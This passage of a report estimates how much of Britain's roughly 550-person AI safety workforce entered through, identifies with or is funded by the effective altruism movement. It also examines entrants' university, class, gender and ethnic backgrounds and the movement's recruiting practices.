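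The technical non-profits and small firms on the list have 46 people between them: 19 at Apollo Research, 10 at the start-up Conjecture, 10 at the London Initiative for Safe AI and its programmes, and seven at three smaller bodies. The policy organisations have 83: GovAI (40), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15), the campaign group ControlAI (10), Forethought (8), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (5) and the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (5). No published figure exists for officials elsewhere in government who work mainly on severe risks from AI, so every figure in that row is an assumption.

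The table leaves out people on short fellowships and the staff of careers services such as 80,000 Hours. It probably counts a few people twice, because AISI's research directors have included university professors and GovAI lends staff to the government. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks counting the field for the training programme MATS, describes the same problems worldwide. Some people were listed in senior positions at four organisations, while contractors, including the author, were not listed anywhere. Organisations that work on several causes were also hard to count, such as the fellowship programme Non-Trivial, which devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI.

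The total is at least consistent with other estimates. If 26% of the world total is still in Britain, Dewi Erwan's estimate of two to three thousand people worldwide would mean 520 to 780 there.

### People who identify as effective altruists

The EA Survey allows a rough estimate of the first group. *EA Survey 2024* found that 13.5% of respondents, about 280 people, lived in Britain. Across all countries, 28.7% of respondents said their main way of doing good was to work full-time on an important cause. At that rate, about 80 of the 280 would do so. If half of those 80 work on AI, and the survey reached half of all such people in Britain, then Britain has about 80 effective altruists in AI safety jobs.

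The high estimate takes into account that British respondents were more engaged in the movement than Americans. Among highly engaged people in all countries, 42.4% worked full-time on an important cause, and the same share of the 280 would be about 119 people. If two thirds of those work on AI and the survey reached only a third of such people, the total is about 240.

The weakest assumption is the share of the movement that the survey reached, because nobody knows how big the movement is. The share working on AI is also a guess, although British respondents rated AI risk more highly than Americans did. People may also be warier of calling themselves effective altruists at work, so an employer's survey of its staff might find fewer of them than an anonymous survey would.

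### People who entered through the movement

Staff biographies and lists of former fellows provide more evidence about the second group. AISI matters most because it employs 210 of the 550 people in the middle estimate. Of its 13 senior and early staff with a public record, two (15%) had earlier ties to organisations on the EA route. Even if those 13 were a random sample of AISI's staff, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 45%. They aren't a random sample, and short biographies leave out courses and student groups, so 15% and 45% are sensible low and high estimates for technical staff.

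Other evidence makes a figure near the bottom of that range less likely. In the three years to March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board listed 215 AISI vacancies, not many fewer than the number of people AISI employs. Members of the movement almost certainly saw them. But an experienced researcher from DeepMind might also have found a job there, so finding a job on the board doesn't mean someone entered the field through it.

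| Employer | Middle headcount | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | 100 | 15% = 15 | 45% = 45 |
| AISI, other staff | 110 | 10% = 11 | 30% = 33 |
| AI companies | 70 | 10% = 7 | 40% = 28 |
| Universities | 60 | 20% = 12 | 50% = 30 |
| Technical non-profits and small firms | 65 | 60% = 39 | 80% = 52 |
| Policy non-profits | 105 | 60% = 63 | 80% = 84 |
| Other government departments | 40 | 5% = 2 | 20% = 8 |
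| Total | 550 | 149 | 280 |

Apart from the row for AISI's technical staff, the percentages are judgements. Those for the non-profits are high because the effective altruism movement founded or funded most of them and many recruit from its fellowships. They go no higher than 80% because the Ada Lovelace Institute and Conjecture, which make up about a fifth of the listed staff in their rows, have other origins. The percentages for AISI's policy and operations staff are lower than for its researchers because many of those staff came from elsewhere in government.

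GovAI's alumni numbers provide a partial check on the policy figures. GovAI had 141 fellows from 2023 to 2025. If 60% of them got longer-term jobs in AI governance, as GovAI reports for earlier fellows, that makes about 85 people. If a third to a half of those jobs were in Britain, GovAI would account for 28 to 42 of the 76 to 125 people that the table implies for policy and government work outside AISI's technical teams. That seems plausible, since GovAI is the largest British programme of its kind and other people came through the civil service network, the Future of Humanity Institute or student groups.

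The uncertain headcounts have little effect on the overall share. Using all the low or all the high headcounts from the first table, with the same percentages, moves it by about one percentage point. A reader who disagrees with the result would do better to change the percentages, starting with AISI's. Raising both of AISI's rows by ten points adds 21 people and increases the national share by almost four points.

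### People paid by the movement's donors

The third group is the easiest to estimate because it depends on employers, not on 550 personal histories. The government pays for AISI and the AI companies pay their own staff, so almost everyone in this group works for a non-profit or a university research group.

Of the 83 people at the listed policy organisations, 58 work for GovAI, Forethought, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main known funders belong to the movement. Including ControlAI, whose funding is less clear, raises the total to 68. If the same proportions apply to the middle estimate of 105 people, the total is 73 to 86. Of the 46 people at technical organisations, 14 work for the London Initiative for Safe AI or Geodesic, a small Cambridge research group. Apollo is hard to classify because it has had grants but also tests AI systems for companies,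 and including its 19 people raises the total to 33. Scaled up to 65 people, the total is 20 to 47.

University groups might add 5 to 20 people on grants from the movement's donors, for a total of 98 to 153. Counting 80,000 Hours' 50 staff as part of the AI safety workforce would raise the share from 18–28% to 25–34%. They could arguably be included because they now work mostly on AI, but they recruit people for the field instead of doing its research or policy work.

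### People who would not otherwise have entered

The fourth group matters most for judging what the movement achieved, and the evidence for it is the poorest. The best approach is to start with the 149 to 280 people who entered through the movement and estimate how many of them it diverted from another career.

Two earlier checks suggest that many of the entrants would have gone into AI safety anyway. Ajeya Cotra's check roughly halved 80,000 Hours' estimate of its effect on its best cases, and the Centre for Effective Altruism rated its funded groups' influence as moderate or strong in only about a quarter of the 86 cases it assessed. Neither check was specifically about British AI safety staff. If a quarter to a half of the entrants would otherwise have done something else, that is 37 to 140 people.

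The figure could arguably be even lower. GovAI's former fellows thought, on average, that the programme had saved them about a year, so many of them might have reached the field without it.

The figure for people understates the movement's effect on the size of the field, because people can owe their jobs to the movement without having taken one of its courses. Somebody who joined GovAI straight from a law firm may never have spoken to a career adviser, but the post would not have existed without Open Philanthropy's grants. The movement also paid for much of the early research that AISI's staff now build on. One could argue for a higher figure on these grounds, but these effects concern how many jobs exist, and adding them would turn an estimate about people's careers into a guess about how British AI policy would have developed without effective altruism. It seems better to keep the two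 separate.

### Technical and policy staff

The table of entrants suggests little difference between technical and policy work. If staff at the companies and universities are counted as technical, the movement's share is 25% to 53% for technical staff and 30% to 49% for everyone else. Policy non-profits have a high share, but AISI and other departments employ many ordinary civil servants, who lower the average.

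Policy and technical staff differ more clearly in who pays them. Between 29% and 34% of policy staff work for an employer that depends on the movement's donors, compared with 8% to 23% of technical staff. A machine learning researcher can work at DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI or a university, while a politics graduate mostly has to choose between the government and a few small non-profits.

Seniority affects the first two measures in different ways. Senior technical researchers such as Geoffrey Irving could build a career in machine learning before any course in AI safety existed. Some senior policy people, such as Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel, came up through the Future of Humanity Institute when it was one of the few places to do this work. Organisations still complain that they can't find enough experienced researchers who need little supervision, and they have to look outside the movement for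 many of them.

Junior researchers are more likely to have come through a fellowship, which is now the usual way into the field. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people worldwide were due to finish a technical AI safety fellowship in 2026, and many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. But younger entrants may be less likely to call themselves effective altruists, since many of the newer courses start with AI.

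### Before and after 2023

The movement's share of the British field was probably higher before 2023, when there were far fewer employers. A rough estimate for that period starts from the 2025 list. Removing British organisations founded in 2023 or later, reducing GovAI to the 20 staff it had in 2023, counting a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's staff and adding back 10 people at the Future of Humanity Institute leaves about 139 people. Of these, 48 (about 35%) worked for an employer that the movement founded or mainly funded: the institute, GovAI, Forethought, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or the Center on Long-Term Risk. The share now is 18% to 28%. Most of the other headcounts are from 2025, so DeepMind and others may have been smaller in 2022 and the true share higher.

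No one has made a similar calculation for how people entered, but it would probably show a larger fall. In 2022 someone in Britain who wanted to work on the dangers of advanced AI would very likely have met the movement through a student group, 80,000 Hours or the Oxford institutes, because hardly anyone else was recruiting for that work. ChatGPT then made the subject familiar to people who had never heard of effective altruism, and the government started hiring. AISI's budget is now £66 million a year, about seven times what GovAI spent in 2025. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, some of whom would once have had to ask Open Philanthropy for money.

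The group can grow even as its share of the workforce falls. Even if all 139 people in the earlier estimate had come through the movement, that would be slightly fewer than the low estimate for today.

The share who entered through the movement could also rise again. Many of the fellowships depend on money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and are growing quickly. MATS reports that 80% of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If British employers fill most of their junior posts from programmes like these, more of the workforce will have come through organisations the movement funds, even as fewer of its members identify with the movement.

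### The ranges, and what would narrow them

| Measure | People | Share of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify as effective altruists | 80 to 240 | 15% to 44% |
| Entered through the movement | 149 to 280 | 27% to 51% |
| Work for an employer mainly funded by its donors | 98 to 153 | 18% to 28% |
| Would not otherwise have entered | 37 to 140 | 7% to 25% |

The low and high figures come from the assumptions above, not from a random sample, so the true values could lie outside these ranges. The third range deserves the most confidence and the fourth the least. Claims that the movement supplied nearly the whole British field, or only a handful of people, would be hard to defend.

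An anonymous staff survey would help most in estimating the share who entered through the movement. AISI could ask its employees whether they had taken a course or fellowship before entering the field, who ran it and whether they consider themselves effective altruists. If the other employers joined in, answers from a random 200 of the 550 people would give the share to within about five percentage points. AISI might not want to ask, given the allegations of 2023, but a university could run the survey and publish only national totals.

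According to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, MATS was expected to publish its count of the field later in 2026. That should improve the headcounts, but it would improve the shares less because they hardly depend on the headcounts. For the third measure, the non-profits would only need to publish what percentage of their income comes from each large donor.

The fourth measure needs a comparison group. GovAI, MATS and LASR Labs keep records of applicants who narrowly missed a place, and could check on LinkedIn how many of them were working on AI safety two years later. If 80% of fellows and 60% of the near misses were in the field, about one fellow in five would be there because of the programme. This would measure the effect of only one step in a career, since many applicants in both groups would already have come through BlueDot or a student group.

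## Class, university and background of those who came this way

The best figures on background come from the effective altruism movement's surveys of its own members, not of British AI safety staff. They cover gender and university fairly well but class poorly.

### What the surveys found

Elite universities stand out most. *EA Survey 2020* found that 8.7% of respondents worldwide had attended Oxford or Cambridge, which together have roughly 1% of Britain's undergraduates. The share among British respondents is probably much higher. In 2024, 4.7% named Oxford and 3.5% named Cambridge. If those are shares of the 1,652 people who named any university, and half of those who named Oxford or Cambridge live in Britain, that half makes up about a quarter of the British respondents.

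Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 20% of respondents had attended one of the world's top 20 universities as undergraduates. In the 2024 survey, about 30% of those who named a university had been to one in the top 25, compared with 18% of respondents in 2022. The increase probably reflects a change in the counting, because the 2022 analysis placed 61% of people outside the top 250 while the 2024 analysis placed nearly 80% inside the top 200, too large a shift for a movement to undergo in two years.

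Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, surveyed people it rated highly and found that 44% had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey.

Parents' education is the most useful measure of class here. In the 2020 survey, 20.5% of respondents living in the UK were the first generation of their family to attend university, compared with 11.5% of those in the United States. First-generation students are probably a majority of all British graduates, because far fewer people went to university when their parents were young. This comparison is rough, since about a third of UK respondents in 2024 had come from another country. Only a small minority of respondents in 2020 said that money or job insecurity had "often" or "always" been a major worry in childhood, but other surveys don't include that question, so there is nothing to compare the result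 with.

| | EA Surveys | British comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attended Oxford or Cambridge | 8.7% worldwide (2020) | About 1% of undergraduates |
| First generation at university | 20.5% of UK residents (2020) | Probably most graduates |
| Women | 26.3% worldwide (2024) | Roughly a fifth to a quarter of technology workers; over half of civil servants |
| Not white | 25% worldwide (2024) | 22% of students at leading universities (2020) |

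The gender balance looks much like that of the technology industry. Men may outnumber women by more in technical AI safety than in the movement as a whole. They made up 82% of those who gave feedback on the 2021 Cambridge course, and male respondents to the 2024 survey were more likely than women to choose research careers. Women more often chose community building, communications or running organisations.

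The civil service Fast Stream has many more women but has had a similar problem with class. The Bridge Group's 2016 review for the Cabinet Office found that the scheme's recruits were less socially diverse than Oxford's students. British charities rarely track their staff's social background. Personnel Today reported on a review in which only one of 100 charities did so.

The effective altruism route seems distinctive in that it combined the gender balance of a technology firm with the university background of an elite graduate scheme, even in jobs that needed neither programming nor a particular degree.

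### How the route became narrow

Much of this followed from where the organisations looked for people. In the autumn of 2016, 80,000 Hours signed up 10,000 students at 12 target universities for its newsletter. It then planned to expand its marketing until it had reached most of its target audience at top universities. A year later, it reasoned that if it engaged 5% of talented young people, about 5% of future leaders in politics, business and science would have been its readers.

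This rested on a belief that a few exceptional people produce most of the good. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours still assumes that career impact is "often heavy-tailed" in the most important areas, meaning that the best careers achieve many times as much as typical ones, and that people who go on to achieve a great deal usually show potential when young. On these assumptions, an adviser with little time should look for exceptional people, and selective universities have already done some of the sorting.

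The first assumption is plausible for research, but the evidence for it came largely from the organisation's own estimates of what a few top careers were worth. The last step is the weakest, because a person can be exceptional without having gone to a famous university. Someone involved in hiring at Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, wrote that the organisation had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs. They had noticed no link between attending an elite university and doing well in the tests, getting hired or succeeding afterwards. This is an impression rather than a statistical result, and graduates of less famous universities may have applied only if they were unusually strong. It is still evidence against judging applicants by their university when an employer can test them.

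A critic within the movement argued that elite universities select for ambition and academic ability, but not obviously for altruism or a willingness to take risks, and that many of their graduates prefer finance, medicine or large technology companies.

Money also affected who could take this route. Frances Ding, a Harvard student whom 80,000 Hours counted among its successes, gave up plans for medical school to work on AI safety, partly because she thought AI developers weren't diverse enough. By December 2016 she had a place on a machine learning programme at Cambridge but didn't know whether anyone would fund it. Students with family money can much more easily accept a place without guaranteed funding. Members of the movement later complained that its career advice had little to offer people who lacked savings or a mentor, or who had a family to support.

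The newer fellowships have reduced this problem, because ERA and LASR Labs pay well by student standards. But both are short, and someone with a mortgage has to leave a permanent job with no guarantee of another. Distance is harder to fix. One applicant in Africa trying to move into AI policy described repeated rejections from fellowships and mentoring schemes, and asked for more openings that didn't require relocation or a long list of credentials.

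The need for personal contact narrowed the route further. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that its most promising readers almost always needed some contact in person before they made a large career change. People already in the right social circles in London, Oxford or Cambridge could get that contact at a party. EA London's attendance records from 2016 to 2018 suggest that women were more likely to miss out. They were as likely as men to come to one event but less likely to come back. They attended talks and reading groups about as often as men did, but were much less likely to go to socials and strategy meetings, where people would have got to know each other.

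A long-serving member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team favours hiding names in the early stages of hiring because staff often know some of the applicants. She found it easier to mark a test fairly when she didn't know whose it was.

### The organisations' own staff

All three full-time core staff at 80,000 Hours in 2014 were white men, as were all seven at the end of 2017. The organisation admitted that it had made little progress since first calling its lack of diversity a problem in 2014. It thought the problem could reinforce itself and that it could lose many good people as a result. About half of its nine or so freelancers were women, and two came from minority backgrounds.

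The staff had tried to address the problem by looking harder for candidates from underrepresented groups, replacing some interviews with trial work and setting salaries by a formula. They had also given extra priority to writing about careers in which women made up more than 45% of younger workers, such as nursing and psychology research. But they were also concentrating their advice on technical AI safety, which worked against these efforts.

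80,000 Hours made hiring at least one person from an underrepresented group a top priority for 2018, and was prepared to spend up to 5–10% of its resources on finding candidates and improving its culture. It hired Michelle Hutchinson as an adviser that year. In 2020 Benjamin Todd reported that it would soon have 13 core staff, two of them (15%) people of colour, up from none.

In February 2020, a member of the effective altruism movement examined the team pages of 21 organisations working on the long-term future, mostly in Britain and the United States. People of colour made up about 14% of the 459 people listed. They held 4% of leadership posts and 25% of support posts. The British organisations outside universities had no people of colour among their core staff, while those inside universities had 15%, below their 22% share of students at leading British universities.

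The author had to judge people's ethnicity mainly from photographs, so individual mistakes are likely, and the count is now almost seven years old. But such errors could hardly explain the gap between leaders and support staff. One reader of Asian descent, whom several AI organisations had tried to recruit, replied that they had never faced discrimination in these circles. They thought different groups might have different interests, and warned against hiring targets that assumed otherwise. Different interests may explain part of the low total, but not why so few of those who joined were in charge.

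### What the narrowness may have caused

Critics argue that people from comfortable backgrounds neglected the harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about benefits or policing, because those harms rarely affected them. The movement's history gives this only limited support. In 2014 its survey respondents were 76% male, and the movement still put global poverty first. Over the next decade the membership became somewhat less male and less white while its concern about AI grew. If background alone determined priorities, that concern should have fallen. The argument about future generations explains the change better.

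A weaker version of the criticism is harder to dismiss. A small staff in Oxford and London had to judge how important each problem was, and none of the published rankings shows how people who had lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm would have judged the same problems. Nobody seems to have asked them, though the case for AI safety might have persuaded them anyway.

The evidence for shared blind spots is better, but it points to close ties more than to class. The Charity Commission's criticisms of Effective Ventures concerned trustees who also worked for funders, and Ajeya Cotra found that 80,000 Hours had been too generous in judging its own results. People from poorer families could have made the same mistakes if they had known each other as well. Career advisers could also hear more agreement than existed. A former organiser wrote on the EA Forum that one person seeking career coaching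 had "pretended to be super interested in AI" because they thought that was the way to get help.

The movement's politics are narrow too. In 2024, 70% of survey respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. This could be a handicap for people who want to persuade ministers of every party, but it didn't obviously hold back AI safety in Britain, where a Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute.

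The claim that the movement missed able people has the most support. Rethink Priorities' experience suggests that attending a famous university was a poor predictor of who would do the job well, at least in the kinds of research it does. This evidence can't show how many good AI safety researchers Britain lost as a result.

### The case for selecting people

80,000 Hours explained on the EA Forum that in 2020 it needed three or four hours of staff time for each person it advised, and could speak to only about a fifth of applicants. It put at least half of its effort into English speakers aged 20 to 35 with a 5% or better chance of entering one of its priority careers. It wanted to serve one audience well before expanding, and hoped that other groups would help the people it couldn't.

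The staff also worried that their articles might encourage unqualified readers to enter fields such as AI policy, where a badly run project could do harm. A field with a few thousand jobs can't employ everyone who wants to join, as many graduates of its courses have found.

These are good reasons to select for ability, but less convincing reasons to look for it mainly at a dozen universities, especially for policy and operations jobs, which don't require advanced mathematics. 80,000 Hours replied to the charge of narrowness that about half the staff of effective altruism organisations had not attended a top-20 university. This shows that the route was open to other graduates, but it also means that about half had attended one, whereas 20% of respondents to the 2019 survey had done so as undergraduates. Even if postgraduate degrees account for some of the gap, the people who got the jobs seem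 to have come from a narrower range of universities than the membership did.

The other defence is that the internet opened the route to everyone. An extra reader costs 80,000 Hours almost nothing, and BlueDot Impact's free online courses reach people who have never been to Oxford. This has probably widened the range of places people come from more than it has improved the gender balance, since the 2021 course was also free, online and open to applicants abroad, and still drew mostly men.

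### Attempts to widen entry

The movement has tried many remedies, but little has been published about the results of most of them. Magnify Mentoring, founded in 2019 to support women, non-binary and trans people, worked with more than 500 people in its first two years. In 2023 it tried a round for underrepresented groups more generally, including people from low-income households. Athena, a mentoring programme for women in AI alignment research, followed in 2024. The number of people mentored shows demand, but judging a mentoring scheme's effect requires knowing how many people entered the field because of it.

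Several organisations found that hiding applicants' names didn't seem to help people from underrepresented groups get through the early stages of hiring. One organisation kept its hiring rounds open until it had suitable candidates from those groups, but dropped this practice after its programmes struggled for months without enough staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team interviewed women who knew four organisations with especially uniform staff. In most cases the interviewer couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed. She had hoped to cover race as well, but only about three people of colour worked at the four organisations combined.

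Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship was much more ethnically diverse. People of colour made up nine of its 15 fellows in early 2020, and improving diversity was one of its stated aims. But it recruited computer science doctoral students, among whom such a mix is normal at leading American universities. The result suggests that organisations could get a more varied intake by recruiting from a more varied pool, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could change who enters the pool. From 2021 to 2023, Open Philanthropy also paid for international students to take up undergraduate places at top British and American universities. That scheme helped people from more countries, but only those whom these universities had already accepted.

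Students elsewhere gained more from the growth of ordinary groups. Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism supported many of these groups, but neither has published figures on how many students from less selective universities went on to AI safety jobs.

Work with school pupils could in principle do the most to widen the range of class backgrounds, because it reaches people before they choose a university. The main British example is Non-Trivial, which runs its fellowships online so that teenagers don't have to pay for travel. But a competitive fellowship may select the same high achievers a few years earlier. One member who ran an after-school programme at a state school said some people in the movement considered it a waste of time because it wasn't aimed at the best pupils. Programmes could test whether they widen access by publishing the share of participants whose parents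 had no degree, and what those participants were doing five years later.

People who joined effective altruism in 2024 were more evenly balanced by gender and more ethnically mixed than earlier arrivals, and the 2022 survey found no sign that women were leaving faster than men. Among all respondents, the white share fell from 83% in 2018 to 75% in 2024, while the share of women rose from 23% in 2014 to 29% in 2022, then fell to 26% in 2024. The 2024 survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the one before, so part of the drop in women's share may reflect who answered.
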